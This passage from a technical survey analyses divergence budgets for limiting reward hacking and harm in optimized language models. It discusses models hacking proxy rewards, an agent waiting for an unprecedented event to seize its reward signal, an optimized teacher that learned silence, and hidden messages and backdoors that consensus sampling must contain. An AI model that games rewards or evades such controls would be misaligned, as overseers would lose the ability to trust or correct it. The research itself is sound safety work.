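Under a KL budget, the best ratio rises exponentially with the score, while under a cap it is flat above the threshold. Suppose again that scores under Q follow a normal distribution and the harmful patches are the highest-scoring millionth. With a budget of 10 bits at order 2, the average score is 3.45 standard deviations and 0.4% of outputs are harmful, compared with 3.37 and 0.1% for the quantilizer and 3.72 and 15% for the exponential tilt. Order 2 therefore closes about a quarter of the score gap between the quantilizer and the tilt, but produces roughly four times as many harmful outputs as the quantilizer.

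### Limited data and errors in the reward model

The strongest argument for order 2 comes from how reward models learn. Developers train them on answers from the base model, so their average squared error is small under Q. After optimization, what matters is the error under P. Putting the size of the error in place of h gives

average error under P ≤ √((1 + χ²) · average squared error under Q)

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on a version of this inequality for pairs of answers. It studies models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. Here, 1 + χ² measures how well the data cover a distribution P. If it is 1,024, learning to do as well as P takes about 1,024 times as many comparisons as learning to do as well as the base.

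The usual methods need enough data to cover every distribution the model might end up with, even if a well-covered one would be good enough. Without that coverage, the model may move to answers that the reward model overrates because the data never included them. Huang and colleagues prove that with a chi-squared penalty, the data only have to cover the distribution one hopes to match, a condition called *single-policy concentrability*.

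In the proof, let ε be the square root of the average squared error under Q, and let β be the strength of the penalty. As the model moves away from the base, the possible overestimate grows like ε√(1 + χ²), while the penalty grows like βχ². The penalty eventually grows faster, so the model can gain at most about ε + ε²/β from errors. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, because χ² can be enormous when KL is small, as with the model that returns one special string.

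In practice, Huang and colleagues penalize the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. With chi-squared alone, the best distribution can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the formula behind direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known direct alignment method. Their algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of each ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm.

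The change has a large effect on the biggest ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no ratio in the ideal solution exceeds

- 1 + R/β with the combined penalty
- e^(R/β) with the KL penalty alone

For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. Halving β roughly doubles the first and squares the second. The combined penalty therefore produces a cap when the reward is bounded, although a trained network may not reach the ideal solution.

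In one of their examples, half of the base model's answers are decent, worth ½. One answer in 20,000 is excellent, worth 1, another one in 20,000 is bad, worth 0, and the rest are also worth 0. If developers collect 10,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither the excellent answer nor the bad one appears in them, and the reward model may then confuse the two. With β = 0.01, the KL-penalized model returns the bad answer almost every time, while the model with the combined penalty returns it 0.24% of the time.

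In this example, raising β to 0.1 solves the problem for KL by cutting the bad answer's share to about 1.5%. But Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no value of β works well for DPO.

They tested the method on summarization with a model of 1 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to judge each summary against a baseline. The table shows how often each model won:

| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared + KL | KL (DPO) |
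|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. The chi-squared version degrades much less when the penalty is weak or training runs too long, partly because adding chi-squared makes the penalty stronger at the same β.

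The theory assumes that each answer has a true reward and that people prefer the answer with the higher reward with a probability that depends on the difference between the two rewards. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that, for such preferences, no method can succeed with data that cover only the best distribution. They offer a repeated version of their algorithm that works if the data also cover a good reply to each rival distribution.

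### Measuring divergence over states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared from a different starting point. They study agents that act over many steps and define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under some base behavior. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing that proxy yields less true reward than the base behavior does.

Their divergence compares *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time that an agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base. After both rewards have been rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1,

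proxy = ρ · true reward + √(1 − ρ²) · e

where e is an error with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base. By the order-2 bound, optimization can raise the average of e by at most √(χ²). Rearranging gives their theorem, with gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

The right-hand side doesn't include the true reward, so developers who know the correlation ρ can check whether an improvement is guaranteed. But if the agent moves far from the base distribution, the guarantee requires a proxy that correlates almost perfectly with the true reward. With normally distributed proxy scores and a Rényi divergence of 10 bits at order 2, the largest possible proxy gain is 3.45 standard deviations, and an improvement is guaranteed only if ρ is above 0.994.

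Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Agents without a penalty learned to block highway on-ramps, which sped up the highway but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns, and in a simulator of diabetes patients, it prioritized saving money on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler and see every tomato plant as watered. In the fifth environment, a language model was optimized against a small reward model, with a larger one providing the true reward.

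The diabetes simulator shows why Laidlaw and colleagues compare states and not just actions. If an agent gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the base, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

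| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base behavior | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
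| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the diabetes simulator, nearly all the benefit comes from comparing states, and switching from KL to chi-squared adds little. In the tomato world, chi-squared adds much more, but only once the penalty covers states. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, extending the KL penalty from actions to states and actions helps about as much as then switching to chi-squared. When the penalty covers states without actions, KL does better than chi-squared in those two simulators. For the language model, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same because it gives a single reply. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

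These figures also use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen using the true reward. Developers who have only the proxy can't choose it that way. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would help in practice.

### Rényi limits on reward gains

Mroueh uses Rényi divergences to limit how much reward optimization can gain. Results of this kind are *transportation inequalities*, which bound how far an average can move in terms of a divergence. The standard KL version, σ√(2·D_KL) for sub-Gaussian scores, depends only on how the scores vary under the base. Mroueh's version also uses their spread after optimization. For any α between 0 and 1,

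E_P[r] − E_Q[r] ≤ √(2[(1 − α)σ_P² + ασ_Q²] · D_α(P‖Q)/α)

where σ_P and σ_Q describe the tails of the score under each distribution. As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL limit, and as α approaches 0 it becomes σ_P√(2·D_KL(Q‖P)). The new limit can be tighter if optimized scores are tightly clustered. Suppose normally distributed scores rise by 3 units while their standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.5. The KL limit on the gain is 3.10 and the limit at α near 0 is 3.07, so the improvement in this case is small.

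Rényi divergences of order below 1 help explain why rewards fall short of the KL limit, but they are a poor choice for a safety budget. In the patch system, a budget of 10 bits at order ½ would permit harm 99.9% of the time, which is even worse than under KL.

Mroueh also extends the limits to the true reward. If the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as the model moves away from the base, the limit on the true gain is the KL limit minus a term for the overestimate. This fits the rise and fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. For best-of-n with a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε, the limit on the true gain exceeds the proxy's limit by less than 2ε. All of these results are upper limits, so they don't guarantee that optimization will raise the true reward.

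### Comparisons in 2026

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyze training with new human comparisons collected along the way. For a large family of divergences, they bound the model's shortfall, which is how far its score falls below the best score attainable under the same penalty. The choice of divergence changes a constant in the bound, which is 1 for KL, less than 1 for chi-squared plus KL, and at least 1 for D_KL(Q‖P). In simulations with ten possible answers, chi-squared plus KL also had a smaller shortfall than KL. This doesn't show that the true reward was higher, because a stronger penalty keeps the best attainable score closer to the base's score, which makes it easier to reach.

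*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) takes a method that learns from both numerical ratings and comparisons and extends it to use the same combined penalty. This makes the penalty easy to adopt, but doesn't show that it prevents rare harm. The experiments by Huang, Laidlaw and their colleagues don't show this either, because they measured average quality.

### Choosing the order

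A common objection to chi-squared is that it makes models too conservative, because it penalizes rare brilliant answers along with rare harmful ones. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a related problem with bonuses meant to make models try unfamiliar answers. Under a KL penalty, a common form of bonus has no effect on which answers the model tries. Under several other divergences, including chi-squared, it pulls the model back toward the base. Their remedy is a bonus that favors answers the base rarely gives. This helps a model discover better answers, but it also uses up the budget on the outputs that a safety limit is meant to restrict.

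Higher-order Rényi divergences are also harder to estimate, because a few rare outputs can account for nearly all of the divergence. Someone who samples 10,000 outputs from the model with one special string has a 99% chance of never seeing that string.

The best order also depends on the kind of harm. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) formalizes this for a controller that steers a noisy system. The controller tries to match a target distribution that favors low-cost paths. Minimizing KL is equivalent to minimizing the average cost. Orders above 1 make the controller risk-averse, so it also avoids variation in the cost, while orders below 1 make it accept more variation in return for a lower average. This supports a high order when catastrophes matter much more than ordinary mistakes. However,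 defining the target distribution requires the cost of every path, which an incomplete specification doesn't supply.

Mironov recommends recording the divergence at several orders and using whichever gives the tightest bound for the event in question. In Mironov's privacy calculations, a fixed list of 13 orders did almost as well as the best possible order.

For the patch system, the order that gives the tightest limit depends on how the system selects its outputs. If scores are normally distributed, the exponential tilt with a KL divergence of 10 bits has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 20 bits, because the divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is proportional to the order. The order-2 formula gives no limit on harm in this case. The tightest limit from any order is 31%, at an order of about 1.4, compared with 55% from KL. The actual rate is 15% if the harmful patches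 score highest. For best-of-1,024, the order-2 limit is 2.3%, and the cap gives the tightest limit, 0.1%.

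## The case that closeness to a learned base is not safety

The limits on harm in the previous sections all depend on the base harm rate p, so developers need a reason to believe that p is small. The usual reason is that the base imitates people, who hardly ever do the harmful thing. But the base can differ from people in rare cases, and *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an optimizer can exploit those differences.

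The argument involves three distributions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, and the *trusted policy* T is the behavior of the people who supply the training data. The base Q is a model trained to imitate T. The optimized distribution P is the result of optimizing for a score while staying close to Q. T only has to be trustworthy in avoiding the particular outcomes that the developers want to prevent.

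### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Training a model to predict data from T minimizes the average of −ln Q(x) over that data, which is D_KL(T‖Q) plus a constant. This divergence is large if Q gives too little probability to something people do, but it hardly changes if Q gives a little probability to something people never do, because the data contain no examples of it. The budget limits D_KL(P‖Q). Safety requires a small D_KL(P‖T), which can be large even when the other two divergences are small.

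Cohen and colleagues show this with two outcomes, one safe and one harmful. Suppose T is never harmful, Q is harmful with probability ε/2 for some ε up to 1, and P is identical to Q. Then

- D_KL(T‖Q) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε
- D_KL(P‖Q) = 0
- D_KL(P‖T) = ∞

In the patch system, suppose human programmers never write the harmful patches, and Q writes one in a million only because it imitates them imperfectly. D_KL(T‖Q) can then be as low as a millionth of a nat, which an ordinary test of the model's predictions would not detect. But a KL budget of 10 bits lets an optimizer raise the probability of a harmful patch from one in a million to 55%.

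A small imitation error does give some protection. Let δ be that error, D_KL(T‖Q), in nats, and let p be Q's probability of harm. If T never does harm, grouping outputs into harmful and harmless shows that −ln(1 − p) is at most δ, so p is also at most δ. A cap of k on the probability ratios then limits harm to kδ. This is a demanding standard, because with a cap of 1,024, guaranteeing harm below 0.1% requires an imitation error below about a millionth of a nat per answer. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the training data, because nobody knows how large δ is in a new kind of situation.

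### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal learner to see whether better training could solve the problem. The learner starts with every computable model of how the demonstrators might behave. A model that takes ℓ bits to write as a program gets an initial weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler models start with more weight. As data arrive, weight shifts toward the models that predicted them best, and the learner's prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, and no computer can run it exactly.

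People choose the first actions in one long history, and the optimizer chooses the rest. An *event* is any condition on the history, such as the next action being likely to send an email to the White House. An event is *unprecedented* if it has never happened before. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

The main theorem considers the moment when an unprecedented event E happens. For any utility function U, and any target v below the best achievable value, some policy exceeds the target at a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

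Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · Q(history)) + d bits

Q(history) is the probability that the ideal learner assigned to everything so far. The third term is the amount of information needed to specify how well the policy has to do, and choosing v so that the product is a simple number keeps this term small. The constant d covers the code for a planner. T doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound doesn't depend on how careful the demonstrators were.

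For each model of the demonstrators, the proof constructs a modified copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then acts as a near-optimal planner for U. The modification adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the copy's initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because the two models predict it equally well. When E happens, the modified copies together therefore still have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and the imitator must give the planner's behavior at least that much probability. An optimizer can then make that behavior certain while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits.

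This argument limits every probability ratio to 2^Δ, not only the average log ratio, so a cap or a Rényi budget of Δ bits permits the same policy. Changing the divergence doesn't help here because the problem is in the base.

An agent doesn't have to use its allowed divergence from the base immediately. It can imitate the base, which adds no divergence, wait for a simple unprecedented event and then change its behavior. Cohen and colleagues worry most about an agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards, because that utility function has a very short program. If the only way to keep rewards near their maximum is to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering, the policy in the theorem does that. This conclusion also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that the agent is capable enough to find the strategy.

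The theorem mainly concerns systems with large budgets over long deployments, and has little bearing on a single patch with a budget of 10 bits. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but it has to cover a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, and even 100 characters of code in an ordinary programming language take up 800 bits. However, Δ is only an upper limit on the bits needed, and some undesirable behaviors may need far fewer.

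### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data affects the bound only through K(E). As the history grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in someone's second month of life with the simplest new event in the past month of an adult's life.

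The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event increases extremely slowly as data accumulates. Reaching a particular step number for the first time is unprecedented, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. For example, a power of two can be described by its exponent. After a million steps, the next power of two has exponent 20, and after a trillion steps it has exponent 40. Writing 40 in binary takes one more bit than writing 20, so a millionfold increase in data makes the event only about one bit more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

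The simplest of these events may be extremely far in the future, but the next power of two always arrives by the time the history has doubled in length. A real neural network probably assigns little probability to people changing their behavior at step 2^40. Cohen and colleagues offer self-driving cars as a more practical parallel, since they keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

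### Total variation does worse

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting this distance instead of KL fails even if the base is a perfect copy of T. Under such a limit, the optimizer makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the score.

Moving a given amount of probability away from the base distribution adds the same total variation distance wherever it goes. With a limit of 0.1, an optimizer can take ten percentage points from ordinary actions and put them all on the highest-scoring action, even if people would never take it. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules this out if the base gives that action zero probability. KL is weak in the main theorem because the learned base hardly ever assigns a probability of exactly zero.

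### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly released base model from Mistral, played the student and was also the base model for the teacher. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

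The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty on each token. When the teacher found a strategy with high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They then built a network that keeps the total KL divergence of each conversation within a set limit, and raised that limit gradually during training. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats (29 bits) and four with 10 nats (14 bits), and discarded one of the four because its teacher had learned much less than the others.

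With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget to move toward silence and sometimes succeeded.

Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, more of them become likely under the base model, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. When the researchers retrained the teachers on longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

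GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

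With a budget of 10 nats, an optimized model can always do something that the base model does in as few as one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the optimized teacher is further from the people who wrote the data than from the base model's imitation of them. But they did not measure this, and web text may include damaged transcripts with blank turns, in which case the base model could be imitating its data accurately.

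The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would avoid, with little divergence from the base model. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether near-optimal strategies are generally simple. It used only one base model, Mixtral, and one task, and the resulting behavior, a teacher being rude, was not catastrophic. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian mixture, although its training minimizes the same divergence from the data.

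Similarly, a contributor to the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* expected the KL term to keep individual sentences natural but do little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the Cohen paper compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to the pixels fool a classifier. The commenter suggested applying KL penalties at several scales, such as to summaries of the text as well as to tokens, but noted that nobody had tested whether strange behavior would produce improbable summaries.

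*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that training a reasoning model conservatively on existing data, so that it stays close to well-supported behavior, amplifies reward hacking when the model later learns online. Developers often train models this way and expect it to make them less likely to exploit a reward model.

Many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty. This doesn't resolve the problem Cohen and colleagues raise, because it leaves even less to keep the model near trusted behavior.

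### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the base. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the source of this remedy, presents an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

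Suppose two models of a programmer remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless patch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Useful patch | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Harmful patch | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.05 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two models equal weight would write a harmful patch 1.5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator would never write one, because it excludes any action that even one plausible model gives zero probability.

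If the true demonstrator is in the plausible set, the pessimistic probability of an action can't exceed its probability under T, so each ratio of P to the pessimistic base is at least as large as the ratio of P to T. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any KL budget measured from the pessimistic base is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the demonstrators. The same reasoning covers caps and Rényi budgets. It also protects against the modified copies in the main theorem, because the pessimistic base gives their actions no more probability than the true model does.

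A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower α is therefore safer, but it keeps more models in the set, so the imitator asks for help more often.

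Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer over time. More precisely, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, taken over an infinite future, has a finite expected value. They also simulated a travel agency assistant who recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three in eight steps needed a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

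The theory guarantees much less than this result. With the α used in the simulation, the proven limit on the total is above 10^50, which is useless for 32,768 steps. Another theorem shows that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, but the limit on their probability under the imitator falls slowly as they become rarer under the demonstrator. For extremely rare events, going from one in N to one in N² under the demonstrator lowers that limit only by a factor of about eight.

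The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be one of the models under consideration, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Developers would have to choose α without knowing the true model's initial weight. Nobody knows how to approximate the method efficiently for language models. Cohen and colleagues consider an ensemble of models a possible first step. But where a mistake could be catastrophic, they would want good reason to believe that no important possibility is missing from the ensemble before relying on it.

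The approach may also limit what a system can do. One LessWrong commenter objected that it works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Another added that rewards can extend beyond human behavior, because a person can recognize a chess win or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying near human behavior could limit superhuman intelligence, and aim for systems that are "decently-superhuman" and avoid catastrophe.

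### Copyright and the overlap of two models

Taking a minimum over models also works without a Bayesian learner. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used it to stop models from reproducing copyrighted training data. For each copyrighted work C, they compare the model with a safe model trained without access to C. A model is *k-near access-free* if it diverges from each of these safe models by at most k bits.

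If the max-divergence is at most k, the probability of reproducing C is at most 2^k times the probability that the safe model would produce something similar by coincidence. For a long text, that coincidence is extremely unlikely. Vyas and colleagues also give a bound for KL divergence, but for that they must also assume that the log ratio is rarely far from its average.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. Whatever the work, one of the two models, q₁ or q₂, has never seen it. They then combine the two:

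p(x) = min{q₁(x), q₂(x)} / Z, where Z = Σ min{q₁(x), q₂(x)}

Z is the *overlap* of the two models, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. Neither p/q₁ nor p/q₂ can exceed 1/Z. For example, suppose each model recites a different memorized work half the time and they otherwise behave identically. Taking the minimum removes both works, and the overlap is one half, so neither ratio can exceed 2.

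Another version draws outputs from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under any one of the safe models. If half the draws pass, the resulting distribution has a cap of 2^(k+1) relative to each safe model. This is a practical way to enforce a cap against several bases at once if the developers can calculate the probabilities.

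These guarantees cover one response at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. The definition gives no protection against a user who sends many prompts, or against a single prompt derived from a work's uncopyrightable ideas.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend this approach to groups of models in which some may be malicious. They are concerned with harms that nobody can detect by examining the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a well-concealed vulnerability in code. Their method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It then repeats the following steps up to R times:

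1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k values. Otherwise, try again.

Consensus sampling abstains if all R attempts fail. Suppose two of three models are safe and the third is malicious. The malicious model produces a harmful patch half the time, and each safe model produces the same patch once in a billion draws. Using the output of a randomly chosen model would return the patch about one time in six. Consensus sampling returns it about once in a billion attempts, because it almost always rejects the patch.

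The proof follows from the acceptance rule. In each round, the probability of drawing an output is the average of all k values. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest values. Over R rounds, the probability of returning the output is at most R times that average. Now pick the s models that are least likely to produce anything unsafe. For every output, the average of the s smallest values is no greater than the average over these s models. Adding up over all unsafe outputs gives

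probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

This is a cap of R relative to the average of the s safest models, and R plays the same role as n in best-of-n. Nobody needs to define or recognize an unsafe output. The cap also limits secret communication, because a malicious model can send at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response.

The drawback is that the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is now the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest values. With three models of which two are safe, Z is at least half the overlap of the safe pair. An overlap of 0.2 then keeps the probability of abstaining at or below 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 attempts and about 1% for 44. But 44 attempts also raise the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off between abstention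 and worst-case risk.

For long texts, the overlap may be tiny even if every model is harmless. Small differences in style, such as a preference for certain punctuation, can accumulate over thousands of words until the models rarely give similar probabilities to the same text. If Z were one in a million, keeping abstention to 1% would take about 4.6 million attempts, and the cap would be just as large. Kalai and colleagues suggest using the method for short or tightly constrained outputs, or training models to stay close to a small, trusted one. They leave most of this problem to future research.

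One test of consensus sampling used three image sources: two ordinary ones and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one attempt and never with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and because the malicious source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made that image easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

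*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which never abstains. If all R attempts fail, it returns one of the rejected candidates, which adds a term to the risk bound:

(1 − Z)^R × probability that the fallback output is unsafe

The extra term is negligible if the models overlap substantially and R is large. If they hardly overlap, the algorithm uses the fallback nearly every time and loses its guarantee. In simulations with adversarial models, the new method returned an answer from a safe model 77% of the time and from an unsafe model 23% of the time. The original abstained 76% of the time, returning an answer from a safe model 13% of the time and from an unsafe model about 12% of the time. For rare and severe harms, the original's frequent abstention may be preferable.

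Consensus sampling also can't remove a fault that the models share. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, would have to be present in more than k − s of the models to defeat the guarantee. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training, work on many models at once. The weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe may also be shared. If every model were an ideal Bayesian imitator, each would give the planner's behavior at least 2^−Δ of its probability after a simple event that is unprecedented for all of them. Even the s smallest values would be at least that high, so consensus sampling would not remove the behavior. The pessimistic imitator avoids this because it compares the individual hypotheses about the demonstrator before averaging them, so the true hypothesis can still keep the behavior's probability low.

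## How heavy are the tails of the error?

Whether a KL budget is enough to limit harm depends partly on how wrong the proxy is about outputs the base distribution rarely produces. An optimizer has to move far from the base to exploit errors that grow slowly as outputs become rarer, but a tiny move may be enough if a few rare outputs have enormous errors.

The proxy score is V + X, where V is an output's true utility and X is the proxy's error. The *tail* of X is the probability, under the base distribution, that X exceeds a large number t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−st) with s > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws have heavy ones. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 4.8 standard deviations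 once in a million draws and by 7.0 once in a trillion. A variable with a power-law tail of t^−3 exceeds 100 once in a million draws and 10,000 once in a trillion.

A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so strictly speaking its errors can't be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether they behave as if they were over the range an optimizer can reach.

### Unlimited score for almost no divergence

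Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues prove an extreme version for proxy scores that are heavy-tailed under the base distribution. In that case, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base is arbitrarily small.

Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, scaling everything else down slightly. Those outputs score more than t, so they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average. For large t, the KL cost is at most about

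(c/t) · ln [1 / Q(score > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose scores are never below 1 and exceed t with probability t^−3, which gives a base average of 1.5. With c = 10:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, base | Probability above t, optimized | Average score | KL in bits | Order 2 in bits | Max-divergence in bits |
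|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.22 | 16.6 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0004 | 26.6 | 43 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10^−27 | 0.000001% | 16.5 | 0.0000006 | 36.5 | 63 |

The average is 11 times that of the base distribution in every row, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. A larger c gives a higher average, and a larger t then brings the divergence back down.

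The higher-order divergences rise instead, so a 10-bit budget at order 2 or a 10-bit cap rules out all three distributions. The order-2 budget works here because a t^−3 tail has finite variance. A t^−1.5 tail has infinite variance, so an order-2 budget also fails against the same construction.

An exponential tail is the boundary case. If scores exceed t with probability e^−t, the negative logarithm of that probability is t, and raising the average by about c in this way requires a divergence of about c nats, however large t is.

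The construction carries over to language models. A model can raise the probability of every text that scores above t by the same factor, and the divergence over texts then equals the divergence over scores. If true utility is light-tailed, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality implies that its average stays close to its average under the base model when the KL divergence is small. The proxy score therefore rises sharply while true utility barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. This result doesn't depend on how error and utility are related. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same work, adds that if utility is also heavy-tailed, its average could fall to minus infinity.

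The theorem shows that such distributions exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They are more worried about training that holds KL near a fixed target. Once the score is very high, a system can hack the reward more severely and still stay near the target by letting the quality of its other answers fall back to the base's level.

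One experiment produced the effect artificially by training a 1-billion-parameter model on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training procedure adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. The model at first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", but later wrote little besides that word and received proxy rewards above a billion.

### When light tails help

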